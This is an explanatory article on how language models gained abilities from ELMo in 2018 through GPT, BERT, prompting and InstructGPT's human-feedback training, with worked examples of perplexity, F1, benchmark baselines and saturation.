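# From ELMo to modern chatbots: how fast language models gained abilities since 2018, and what that pace says about future gains

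## What a language model is and how its skill is measured

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting what comes next from what came before. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM coined the term in work on speech recognition that began in 1975. A speech recogniser needs a language model to rank "I will be back soonish" above the similar-sounding "I will be bassoon dish". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are also built on language models, which are far larger and have had further training. Most of the progress from ranking phrases to writing essays and software has come since 2018.

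### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates next-word prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". The example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and divides the rest among other words. To write text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot writes its entire reply by repeating these steps, whatever the reply's length.

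A language model's unit of text is the token, which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Most common English words are one token each. In one textbook's example, the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy is 27 tokens long.

Modern language models are neural networks, which are large arrangements of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. The weights, together with added constants called biases, are the model's parameters, and their values store what the model has learned. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters.

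Training sets those values. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text. At each position, it compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Because the correct answers are already in the text, nobody has to label it by hand, and developers can train on enormous amounts of it (over 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B). This first, general stage is called pretraining. It teaches more than grammar. For example, a model that gives a high probability to the right word after "The square root of 4 is" has learned a little arithmetic.

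Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a narrower set of examples. Jurafsky and Martin show why it is needed with an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Given the instruction to translate "The small dog" into French, a model continued with "The small dog crossed the road," which is a plausible next sentence but not a translation. Fine-tuning on many instructions paired with good responses makes a useful continuation probable.

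### Perplexity

The oldest way to score a language model is to give it text that was not in its training data and see how much probability it assigned to the words that actually occurred. Suppose a model reads "The dog chased its tail" and, after the first word, assigns these probabilities to the words that follow (the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy):

| Actual next word | Probability the model gave it | Log loss |
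|---|---|---|
| dog | 1/16 | 4 |
| chased | 1/32 | 5 |
| its | 1/4 | 2 |
| tail | 1/2 | 1 |

The log loss of a word is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, or more simply the number of times one must halve 1 to reach that probability. The four losses add up to 12, so the average is 3. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss, here $2^3 = 8$. Over this sentence the model was as unsure as if it had chosen evenly among eight words each time. In general, for a text of $N$ predicted words,

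$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(w_i \mid \text{the words before } w_i)}$$

Lower perplexity is better. If the sentence had ended in "shadow", and the model had given that word a probability of only 1/32, the average loss over the four words would have been 4 and the perplexity would have doubled to 16.

According to the course notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, and one that guessed evenly over its whole vocabulary would have a perplexity equal to the size of that vocabulary. Real models fall in between, and using more context lowers their perplexity. Simple counting models trained on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal have perplexities of 962 if they ignore context, 170 if they look at one preceding word and 109 if they look at two.

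Perplexities are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary and a test text, and they measure only prediction. Jurafsky and Martin, in the chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026), call perplexity an intrinsic measure and say the best test is extrinsic, which means putting the model into an application, such as a translation system, and seeing whether the application improves. Lower perplexity usually comes with better performance in applications but does not guarantee it.

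### Word embeddings and their defect

A neural network works on numbers, so each word must be converted into a list of numbers, called a vector. These vectors are called word embeddings if words used in similar ways have similar vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, a method for learning good embeddings with little computation. One of its two versions takes each word of a text in turn, predicts the words within about ten places on either side, and adjusts the vectors to improve those predictions. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. After training, users keep only the vectors, not the predictions.

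Differences between these vectors can also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The method is less reliable than this famous example suggests. In one comparison of methods, on a test of 19,544 such analogies, this version of word2vec correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, though the scoring counted synonyms as errors. GloVe, which Stanford researchers released in 2014, produces similar vectors differently, using counts of how often words occur near one another.

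Both methods produce a fixed dictionary with one vector per word, which handles phrases and ambiguous words poorly. In a second paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) observed that nobody could work out the meaning of "Air Canada" from the meanings of "Air" and "Canada". They found common phrases and gave each its own vector. This does not help with a single word that has several meanings. "Club" has the same vector in sentences about golf, dancing and sandwiches, a blend of all three meanings, so any program that uses the vector still has to work out which one the writer meant. A contextual embedding avoids this problem because a network computes a new vector from the whole sentence each time the word appears.

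### LSTMs and transformers

To do that, a network must combine the words of a sentence, and two designs for doing so matter here.

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers that summarizes everything so far. At each step, it calculates a new summary from the old one and the current word. In a plain recurrent network, old information fades quickly. The LSTM (for "long short-term memory", a design from 1997) adds gates, which are learned controls over how much of the summary to erase, how much of the new word to write in and how much to pass on. For example, after "The keys to the old wooden cabinet in the hall", the next word should be "are", not "is". To predict this, an LSTM must retain the information that the subject is plural through eight updates of the summary. LSTMs often do so, but they are less likely to retain information over hundreds of words.

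The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation, replaces the running summary with an operation called attention. At every position in the text, the network scores how relevant each other position is, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from the other positions according to their shares. It repeats this operation in each layer. "Hall" can draw on "keys" directly, even when hundreds of words separate them. In a model that predicts the next token, each position can draw only on earlier ones, because the later ones include the token to be predicted. Other transformers, such as Google's BERT, use the text on both sides and learn by filling in blanked-out words.

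The design also suits modern chips. A transformer in training can process all the positions of a passage at once, whereas an LSTM must process the words one after another. This made much larger training runs practical. However, the number of pairs of positions a transformer must compare grows with the square of the text's length.

### Benchmarks, F1 and human baselines

Most users care less about how well a model predicts text than about whether it can do tasks for them. Researchers test this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The simplest rule is accuracy, the percentage of items a model gets right. MMLU, a benchmark from 2020 that long served as a standard measure of knowledge, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including medicine and law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%, and a score of 30%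 is only slightly better than chance. High scores can also mislead, because models train on text from the web, where many benchmarks are available. A model may therefore have been trained on the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination.

Accuracy needs answers that are plainly right or wrong, and many answers are partly right. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, dealt with this in a reading test of 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles, in which each answer is a stretch of words from the article. They scored it in two ways. Exact match gives credit only for an answer identical to a reference answer. F1 gives credit for overlap. Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the model's answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" (the scoring ignores "the"). Two of the answer's four words are in the reference, a precision of 0.5, and both of the reference's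 words are in the answer, a recall of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

Exact match gives the same answer zero. A benchmark's F1 is the average over all its questions, usually written on a scale of 100.

A score means more beside a human baseline, but the baseline depends on how researchers measure it. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question from crowdworkers, then treated the second answer as the human attempt and the rest as the references. People scored 86.8 F1 by this method, and the best program the researchers built scored 51.0. But the workers earned $9 an hour, at a suggested pace of five questions every two minutes, and most of their disagreements were over how many words to include. The 86.8 therefore measures how closely one hurried reader's highlighting matched that of others,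 not the upper limit of human reading ability.

The human baseline on SQuAD depends on which questions are used and how human performance is measured. The same procedure gave 90.5 on a separate portion of the questions. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival benchmark, used a different method and reports a human score on SQuAD of only 80.7. The best published program at that time scored 77.8, about three points below the lower baseline and nearly thirteen below the higher one. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) uses a baseline of 91.22, which programs passed in September 2018. With the 80.7 baseline, the date would have been earlier. Anyone who dates an ability by when a model "beat humans" therefore has to state which humans were tested and how they were scored.

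### Saturation

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top and it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for this: that the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and that their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still outscore the others.

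To measure how closely the top scores bunch together, they compute $R$, the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap. Their index is $e^{-R^2}$, which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

The "nearly half" count depends heavily on one assumption. Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100 (the square root), so that a few huge tests, which have little statistical noise, would not distort the comparison. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best 90%, the index is about 0.78, which they class as high. With all 10,000 questions counted, the same gap is almost five times the uncertainty, and the index is practically zero. With the full counts, the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated hardly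 changed, so it is fairly reliable, but fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five classes.

Several models now score above 90 on MMLU, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Developers may be dropping the benchmark because it no longer separates the best models, though they may have other reasons to leave a score out. A curve that climbs steeply and then flattens at 95% may look like a slowdown in progress when the test has too few hard questions left. It may equally mean that models have mastered the task, and the curve alone cannot show which explanation is right.

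In February 2018 the leading language model was ELMo, which was built from LSTMs and supplied contextual embeddings to other programs. By late 2026 language models write long texts, answer expert questions and complete software projects. The questions here are what a model could and could not do in early 2018, how fast new abilities came on measures that neither saturate nor depend on the choice of baseline, and what future progress that pace is evidence for.

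## ELMo: what it could and could not do in 2018

ELMo, short for Embeddings from Language Models, turned each word of a sentence into numbers that a second program could use to pick out the names in a news story, for example, or to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, tested it on six such tasks and reported a new record on every one. ELMo was not normally used to write text.

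### From letters to vectors

ELMo computes three vectors for each word, one at each layer. The bottom layer uses only the word's spelling. It scans the word with 2,048 filters, each of which responds to a short run of characters, and condenses the results into 512 numbers. ELMo can therefore handle a surname or misspelling that never occurred in its training text, whereas word2vec and GloVe have no entry for such a word. The bottom layer ignores context, so "club" still has the same numbers in every sentence.

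The LSTMs add context. ELMo contains a forward language model, which reads from left to right and predicts the next word, and a backward one, which reads from right to left and predicts the previous word. Each has two LSTM layers, with the lower layer's output feeding the upper layer. In "She swung the club at the ball", the forward model reaches "club" after processing "She swung the", and the backward model reaches it after processing "ball the at". At each LSTM layer, ELMo joins the forward model's 512 numbers to the backward model's 512. The resulting vector of 1,024 numbers can reflect both "swung" and "ball". The two directions are combined only in this join, so the forward model never uses words to the right, and the backward model never uses words to the left.

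Training improves both models at once. For a text of $N$ words $t_1, \dots, t_N$, it adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\log p(t_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}) + \log p(t_k \mid t_{k+1},\dots,t_N)\Big)$$

In "The dog chased its tail", one of ELMo's two models estimates the probability of "chased" given "The dog", and the other estimates it given "its tail". The training objective includes the log of each probability. The models share the spelling layer and the final step that converts numbers into word probabilities, but each has its own LSTM weights.

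ELMo was trained on the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of news sentences totaling about 0.8 billion words. After ten passes through it, ELMo had a perplexity of 39.7, averaged over the forward and backward directions.

Other models already predicted the same text better than ELMo. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced the collection and reported a perplexity of 67.6 for a counting model that looked at the four preceding words. Three years later, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) reported 30.0 for a single LSTM model and 23.7 for several models combined. Peters and colleagues took the design of the model that scored 30.0 and halved its dimensions, so that ELMo would need little enough computation to run inside other programs. ELMo still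 led the field in early 2018 because its vectors improved those programs.

ELMo also took little computing power to train. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) reports that it was trained for two weeks on three GTX 1080s, a graphics card made for video games. The model has 93.6 million parameters, according to AllenNLP, the Allen Institute's language software project. Llama 3.1 405B has more than 4,000 times as many.

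### The weighted sum, and how programs used it

A task program needs one vector per word, and ELMo has three. The simplest solution is to keep only the top one. Peters and colleagues instead let each task program learn its own mixture:

$$\text{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j\, h_{k,j}$$

Here $h_{k,j}$ is the vector for word $k$ at layer $j$ (0 for the spelling layer, 1 and 2 for the LSTM layers). The weights $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ scales the result to suit the program that receives it. The table shows the calculation for "club" in two sentences, using invented two-number vectors.

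| Layer | Weight | "Club" in a sentence about golf | "Club" in a sentence about dancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Lower LSTM | 0.5 | (2, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Upper LSTM | 0.3 | (4, −2) | (−2, 4) |
| Weighted sum | | (2.4, 1.4) | (0.6, 1.2) |
| ELMo vector, with $\gamma = 0.5$ | | (1.2, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.6) |

The spelling layer contributes the same numbers both times, and the LSTM layers pull the two results apart.

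To use ELMo, a developer started with a program designed for one task and a set of hand-labelled examples. The developer froze ELMo's weights, attached the ELMo vector to the program's existing embedding for each word, and used the examples to train the program's own weights, the three mixing weights and $\gamma$. A program trained to find names could only find names. The next task needed another program and another set of labelled examples (SNLI, one of the six tasks, has about 550,000 labelled sentence pairs).

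In most cases, Peters and colleagues trained ELMo for one extra pass over the task's text, ignoring the labels, before freezing it. On SNLI, this cut perplexity from 72.1 to 16.8 and raised accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%. On film reviews, it made almost no difference to the final score.

### Results on six tasks

The scores for SNLI and SST-5 are accuracy, and the rest are F1.

| Task | What the program has to do | Previous best | Without ELMo | With ELMo | Errors removed |
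|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a passage | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 24.9% |
| SNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 5.8% |
| Semantic role labelling | Work out who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17.2% |
| Coreference | Group the phrases that refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 9.8% |
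| Named entities | Mark the names of people, places and organisations | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 | 21% |
| SST-5 | Rate a sentence from a film review on a five-step scale | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 6.8% |

The last column gives the gain as a percentage of the room left for improvement. On SQuAD, the program without ELMo scored 18.9 points below 100, and ELMo recovered 4.7 of those points, or 24.9%. The paper's text gives the range as 6 to 20%, but its table shows both SQuAD and named entities above 20%, and the arithmetic supports the table.

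One of ELMo's six records, on SNLI, is really a tie, because the margin over the previous best was 0.1 points and ELMo's own score varied by 0.17 points between training runs. On the other five tasks, the margins ranged from 0.3 points on named entities to 3.2 on coreference. Researchers were impressed that one pretrained network, not designed for any of these tasks, improved six quite different programs.

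### What the vectors contained

Peters and colleagues illustrate the effect of context with the word "play". In GloVe, its nearest neighbours include "playing", "game", "players" and "football", a mix of nouns and verbs mostly related to sport. With ELMo, one can search for the use of "play" closest to its use in a given sentence. For a baseball report about a "spectacular play", the closest match was a sentence praising another ballplayer's "excellent play". For a sentence about an actress who had signed up for a Broadway play, the closest match was about actors with good parts in a successful play.

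Two examples are weak evidence, but the ELMo paper also reports a broader test of word meanings. Using texts in which people had marked the meaning of each word, the researchers averaged ELMo's vectors for each meaning. They then gave each new occurrence of a word the meaning whose average was nearest. With the upper LSTM layer, this method scored 69.0 F1, close to the 70.1 of the best specialised system. But a program that ignores the sentence and always picks the first meaning listed in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, scores 65.9. Using context therefore added only about three points for ELMo and four for the specialised system.

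The grammar test was to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, using only a very simple classifier on top of the vectors. The lower LSTM layer did better, with 97.3% accuracy against 96.8% for the upper one (the best specialised system had 97.8%). Because the layers are good at different things, a task program can gain a little by mixing them. On one portion of SQuAD, the program scored 80.8 without ELMo, 84.7 with the top layer alone and 85.2 with a learned mixture of the layers.

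In practice, ELMo reduced the amount of labelled data a program needed. In semantic role labelling, a program with ELMo trained on 1% of the examples did about as well as a program without it trained on 10%. With the full set, the program without ELMo took 486 passes through the data to reach its best score, and the one with ELMo beat that score by the tenth pass. ELMo's vectors already contained much of what the program would otherwise have had to learn from hand-made labels.

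Research outside the original laboratory supported these findings. In *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing*, Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2019) added contextual embeddings to two types of program that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, and tested them in 13 languages. Both types became more accurate on longer sentences, even though the ELMo models were trained on only 20 million words per language.

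### Why it could not follow instructions or write essays

ELMo turned each word in a sentence into three lists of 1,024 numbers, so a ten-word sentence produced 30 lists, according to the documentation for *bilm-tf*, AllenNLP's code for training and running the model. A user could not type in a request and read a reply, for three reasons. Any one of these reasons can apply to a model without the others.

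ELMo had no interface for instructions, partly because of how people thought of language models at the time. Later in 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues showed in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, that a bare language model can do some tasks with no second program. To judge a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Such methods gave less steady results with an LSTM than with a transformer. Jozefowicz and colleagues mention earlier LSTM models, trained on film subtitles, that could produce basic answers to questions about the colours of objects or facts about people. LSTMs could therefore answer simple questions if their training text contained conversation, but ELMo was trained on news. Before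 any extra training, its perplexity was 99 on SQuAD's Wikipedia passages and 158 on the questions about them, which suggests that its training text contained few questions.

Size was another cause, though it explains less than one might expect among the 2018 models. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) gave the smaller version of Google's model 110 million parameters to match the size of OpenAI's GPT. Both models outperformed ELMo, though they were less than a fifth larger. Shrinking ELMo also did little harm to its vectors. AllenNLP's smallest version, with 13.6 million parameters, scored 83.6 on semantic role labelling, one point below the full model. But these are all labelling and classification tests, so they don't show how much a small model loses when it has to keep a long text consistent or recall facts, where it has far less room to store what it needs.

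The third cause was the training text, the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, which Chelba and colleagues built from news that the organisers of a 2011 translation workshop had put online. They removed duplicate sentences, which cut the text from 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion, and the remaining sentences are in random order. They warn that the benchmark is no use for testing models that capture context across sentence boundaries. AllenNLP's instructions for training ELMo specify these shuffled files, with one sentence per line.

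ELMo was trained on shuffled sentences, so its training text contained no intact paragraphs. Training rewards a model for remembering words that help it predict later ones. When sentences are shuffled, the previous sentence doesn't help predict the next, so training does not reward remembering anything past a full stop. Rival teams in 2018 saw this as a serious defect. Radford and colleagues, who trained on over 7,000 unpublished books instead, wrote that shuffling destroys "long-range structure", and Devlin and colleagues called it critical to use whole documents. Neither team trained the same model on both ordered and shuffled text, so their papers do not show how much shuffling hurt performance. It almost certainly made models worse at writing, though, because a model cannot learn from isolated sentences how one follows from another.

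The news in the benchmark was also old. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo et al., 2021) argues that the benchmark's knowledge goes steadily out of date, and that the benchmark rewards models for sounding like news articles whether or not what they write is true.

### Unable to write, or never asked to?

The forward half of ELMo is an ordinary language model, so it could in principle have written sentences by continuing a phrase such as "The minister" one word at a time. The backward half would be useless for this, since it works from later words, which do not exist yet. Still, it seems wrong to call ELMo unable to write just because its makers used it for something else.

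Some evidence of what such a model would have written comes from Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*. To create wrong answers for a multiple-choice test, they had an LSTM language model write endings for half-finished captions of video clips. This model was narrower than ELMo, with 512 units per layer to ELMo's 4,096, and had trained on pairs of sentences from books and then on captions. Crowdworkers, who did not know which endings were real, sorted them into three classes:

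| Source of the ending | Likely | Unlikely | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real caption | 80.3% | 19.0% | 0.7% |
| LSTM language model | 33.3% | 57.5% | 9.1% |

Workers accepted nine in ten of the generated endings as English and judged a third plausible. These figures somewhat overstate the model's ability, because the workers saw only endings that had survived a filter, which favoured those that simple classifiers could not tell from real ones by their style. The endings were also short, at 25 tokens or fewer. Zellers and colleagues describe the typical generated ending as using words that suit the topic but making little physical sense.

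ELMo's forward half could probably have written a sentence of news about as well, though it was not used that way. It could not have written a paragraph or an essay, because its training had given it no means of carrying a subject from one sentence to the next. The early 2018 baseline for measuring later progress in writing is therefore a model that could write a grammatical but often senseless sentence, rather than zero.

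### Overtaken within the year

Two new benchmarks in 2018 showed how much programs still could not do, even when ELMo worked as designed. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), released in April, combined nine tests of sentence understanding into one average score. In one test, a program judges whether a sentence is grammatical. In another, it judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The best program in the paper scored 70.0 with ELMo and 65.6 without it. On a test of what pronouns refer to, none of the paper's programs did better than always giving the more common answer.

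Wang and colleagues also wrote a set of sentence pairs to probe specific weaknesses. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" does not imply "I have never seen a hummingbird", although the two differ by only two words. The best program, again one with ELMo, scored 28 on a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect performance earns 100. Six language researchers averaged 80 on a sample of the pairs. Many programs relied on single words such as "all", which often indicate the answer, and failed when the answer depended on the logic of the whole sentence.

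SWAG followed in August. Each of its 113,000 questions describes a situation from a video and offers four ways it might continue, the real one and three written by the LSTM. The best program Zellers and colleagues tested used ELMo and chose correctly 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the same program with GloVe. The wording of the endings must have given some answers away, because a program with ELMo vectors that read only the endings still scored about 43%, where guessing gives 25%.

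The mistakes are clearly failures of common sense. After "He pours the raw egg batter into the pan", the best program assigned 93% of its confidence to the man dropping the pan onto a plate, and 5% to the sensible continuation, in which he moves the pan around to shuffle the eggs. Zellers and colleagues asked people to compare 100 of the program's wrong choices with the real endings. The most common complaint, in about half the cases, was that the real ending fitted the situation better. Only about a sixth of the complaints were that the program's choice was malformed.

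In October Devlin and colleagues published BERT. Like OpenAI's GPT, released a few months earlier, it was a transformer that developers fine-tuned in full for each task, instead of freezing it and feeding its vectors to a second program.

| Benchmark | Best program with ELMo | OpenAI's GPT | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59.2 | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85.0 to 88.0 |
| GLUE, without the pronoun test | 71.0 | 75.1 | 82.1 | not reported |

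On SWAG, a gap of nearly 29 points between the best program and people nearly closed in about two months. The lower human score comes from one expert, the SWAG paper's lead author, and the higher one from the majority vote of five crowdworkers. Both are based on just 100 questions, so each has a margin of error of six or seven points either way, which is too wide to tell whether BERT or the people did better. Matching people on SWAG did not mean that BERT had human common sense, since it could also exploit any clues in the wording.

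The GLUE row slightly exaggerates the jump. Wang and colleagues had not tuned their ELMo programs for each test, and the best specialised systems before GPT averaged 74.0 on the same tests. BERT's lead over the best systems available in the spring was therefore about 8 points, not 11.

BERT's gains over ELMo were also uneven. On named entities, one of ELMo's original six tasks, BERT raised the score only from 92.2 to 92.8. Using the smaller BERT in ELMo's way, frozen and with a separate program on top, lowered the score on that task by only 0.3 points. ELMo's approach was still nearly as good as anything available for labelling the words in a sentence, but it fell far behind on tests like SWAG, which require predicting what would happen next.

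## How one model came to do many tasks without retraining

Suppose someone wants a computer to judge whether this film review is favourable: "The plot makes no sense, but I laughed all the way home." With ELMo, in early 2018, a developer needed a second program to classify sentences, thousands of reviews labelled by people, and the skill to train the program on them. Now anyone can paste the review into a chatbot and ask. Researchers removed these requirements one or two at a time, mostly between 2018 and 2022, and later changes in method have mainly helped with harder tasks.

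### Fine-tuning the whole network

OpenAI's first GPT model, which people now call GPT-1, did away with the second program in June 2018. After reading the review, GPT-1 has a list of 768 numbers at the final token. Radford and colleagues added a single step that turns this list into a probability for each label:

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{review}) = \text{softmax}(hW)$$

Here $h$ is the list, $W$ is a table of weights with one column per label, and softmax converts the resulting scores into positive shares that add up to 1. With two labels, $W$ has 768 × 2 = 1,536 weights, while GPT-1 itself has over 100 million. The developer then trains both $W$ and GPT-1's own weights on the labelled reviews, whereas ELMo's weights stayed frozen. Three passes through the examples were enough for most tasks.

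Tasks that involve two texts didn't need a new network either. To test whether one sentence implies another, Radford and colleagues joined the two sentences with a dollar sign and gave them to the model as one text.

Google's BERT, released that October, followed the same procedure after a different kind of pretraining. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in a text and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a blank and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged, so that the network would not depend on blanks, which never occur in fine-tuning. Reading in both directions suits classification but not writing, and today's chatbots follow GPT's left-to-right design.

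On a standard test of film-review sentences, with about 67,000 training examples, accuracy rose only from 90.4% for a program with ELMo to 91.3% for GPT-1 and 94.9% for the larger version of BERT. An older specialised system had already reached 93.2%. The new approach mainly reduced labour. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results from the pretrained model in an hour on one of Google's AI chips. But a developer still had to find labelled reviews, and the result was a complete copy of the network that could only judge reviews, so the next task needed another copy.

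### Prompting

Prompting gets a model to do a task through its input alone. Radford and colleagues had tried it on GPT-1 by adding "very" to the end of a review and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Both probabilities are small because many other words could follow. If "positive" has a probability of 0.003 and "negative" 0.001, "positive" has 0.003/0.004, or 75%, of their combined probability, so the review is classified as positive. Methods like this worked better and better as pretraining went on, although nobody had trained the model on the tasks. Radford and colleagues suggested that a model learns to do many tasks because doing them helps it predict text.

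OpenAI made prompting the main way to use GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. The training text came from about eight million web pages, where answers follow questions and ratings follow reviews. The researchers got the model to summarize an article by adding "TL;DR:" after it, as internet users do before a short version of a long post. A user could get it to judge a review by adding a phrase that made the verdict a likely next word. Fine-tuned models were still far better at most such tasks.

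GPT-3 followed in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* shows that a much larger model does better when the prompt also contains a few worked examples. For instance, a user might type four reviews, each followed by "Verdict:" and the right label, then a new review followed only by "Verdict:". The model's weights do not change. When it predicts the next token, attention lets it use the earlier reviews and their labels, and the pattern makes one of the two labels much more probable than any other word. The examples also show what the user means by a verdict, which could otherwise be about the acting or the age rating. The examples no longer have any effect once the user starts a new text.

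Four labelled reviews are much easier to find than 67,000, but GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a user with thousands of labelled reviews could fit no more than a few dozen in a prompt. Writing good prompts also took skill. For a later experiment in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), two of the researchers competed to write an opening text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Each spent an hour trying out openings, and the team used the winner's.

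### Training on human preferences

GPT-3 needed such help because a pretrained model may continue a request instead of answering it. Ouyang and colleagues trained it further in three steps to correct this, and OpenAI released the resulting models, called InstructGPT, in January 2022.

The researchers first had about 40 contractors demonstrate good replies to requests. Some requests came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors wrote others themselves because few people sent GPT-3 plain instructions at the time. For the film review, a contractor might write "Favourable. The critic finds the plot weak but enjoyed the film." The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies to about 13,000 prompts, using the same next-token training as in pretraining.

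Good replies are slow to write, and it is quicker to say which of several is best. For the next step, the fine-tuned model produced between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. Nine ranked replies give 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse member. The researchers used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. For a better reply $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, training reduces

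$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model gives the better reply 1.5 and the worse one −0.5, the difference is 2, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 2.13, so training raises the better reply's score relative to the worse one's. The reward model can then score replies that no contractor has seen.

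The last step is reinforcement learning, which means training on a score for the model's own attempts instead of on correct text. The model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The quantity to maximise is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

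where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the model gave the reply after the demonstrations and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the probability it gives now. The subtracted term is a penalty for drifting. If the model has made a reply 100 times as probable as before, the penalty is $\beta \times \log 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. Without it, the model could move towards strange texts that happen to score well because the reward model never saw anything like them. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because the models had otherwise become worse at tasks such as SQuAD.

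In the best-known result, contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Most of the test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, which could have favored InstructGPT, but the preference held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. It also held among contractors who had produced none of the training data.

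OpenAI's rivals took a cheaper approach, rewriting existing benchmarks as instructions and fine-tuning models on them. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% of the time. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classifying film reviews, but classification made up only 3.5% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while 45.6% were for a piece of writing.

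A model trained this way produces what raters like, which is not always what users need. OpenAI (2022) admits in its launch post for ChatGPT that the chatbot was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

### Ability and access

Language models can gain in ability or in access. A model's ability is what it can do with its weights unchanged, under the best prompt anyone could find. Access depends on how much skill, money or permission a person needs to get that performance. Concluding from the 1.3-billion-parameter result that a little human feedback does as much as a hundredfold increase in size confuses these two kinds of gain.

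Contractors' preferences reflect both a model's ability and how pleasant it is to use. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) isolates ability better, with a task in which models had to remove offensive words from a sentence. The InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters was more pleasant to use than the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion, but it succeeded only 2.5% of the time, against 38.5% for GPT-3. InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters succeeded 35.6% of the time, so on this task larger size greatly improved the result and instruction training did not.

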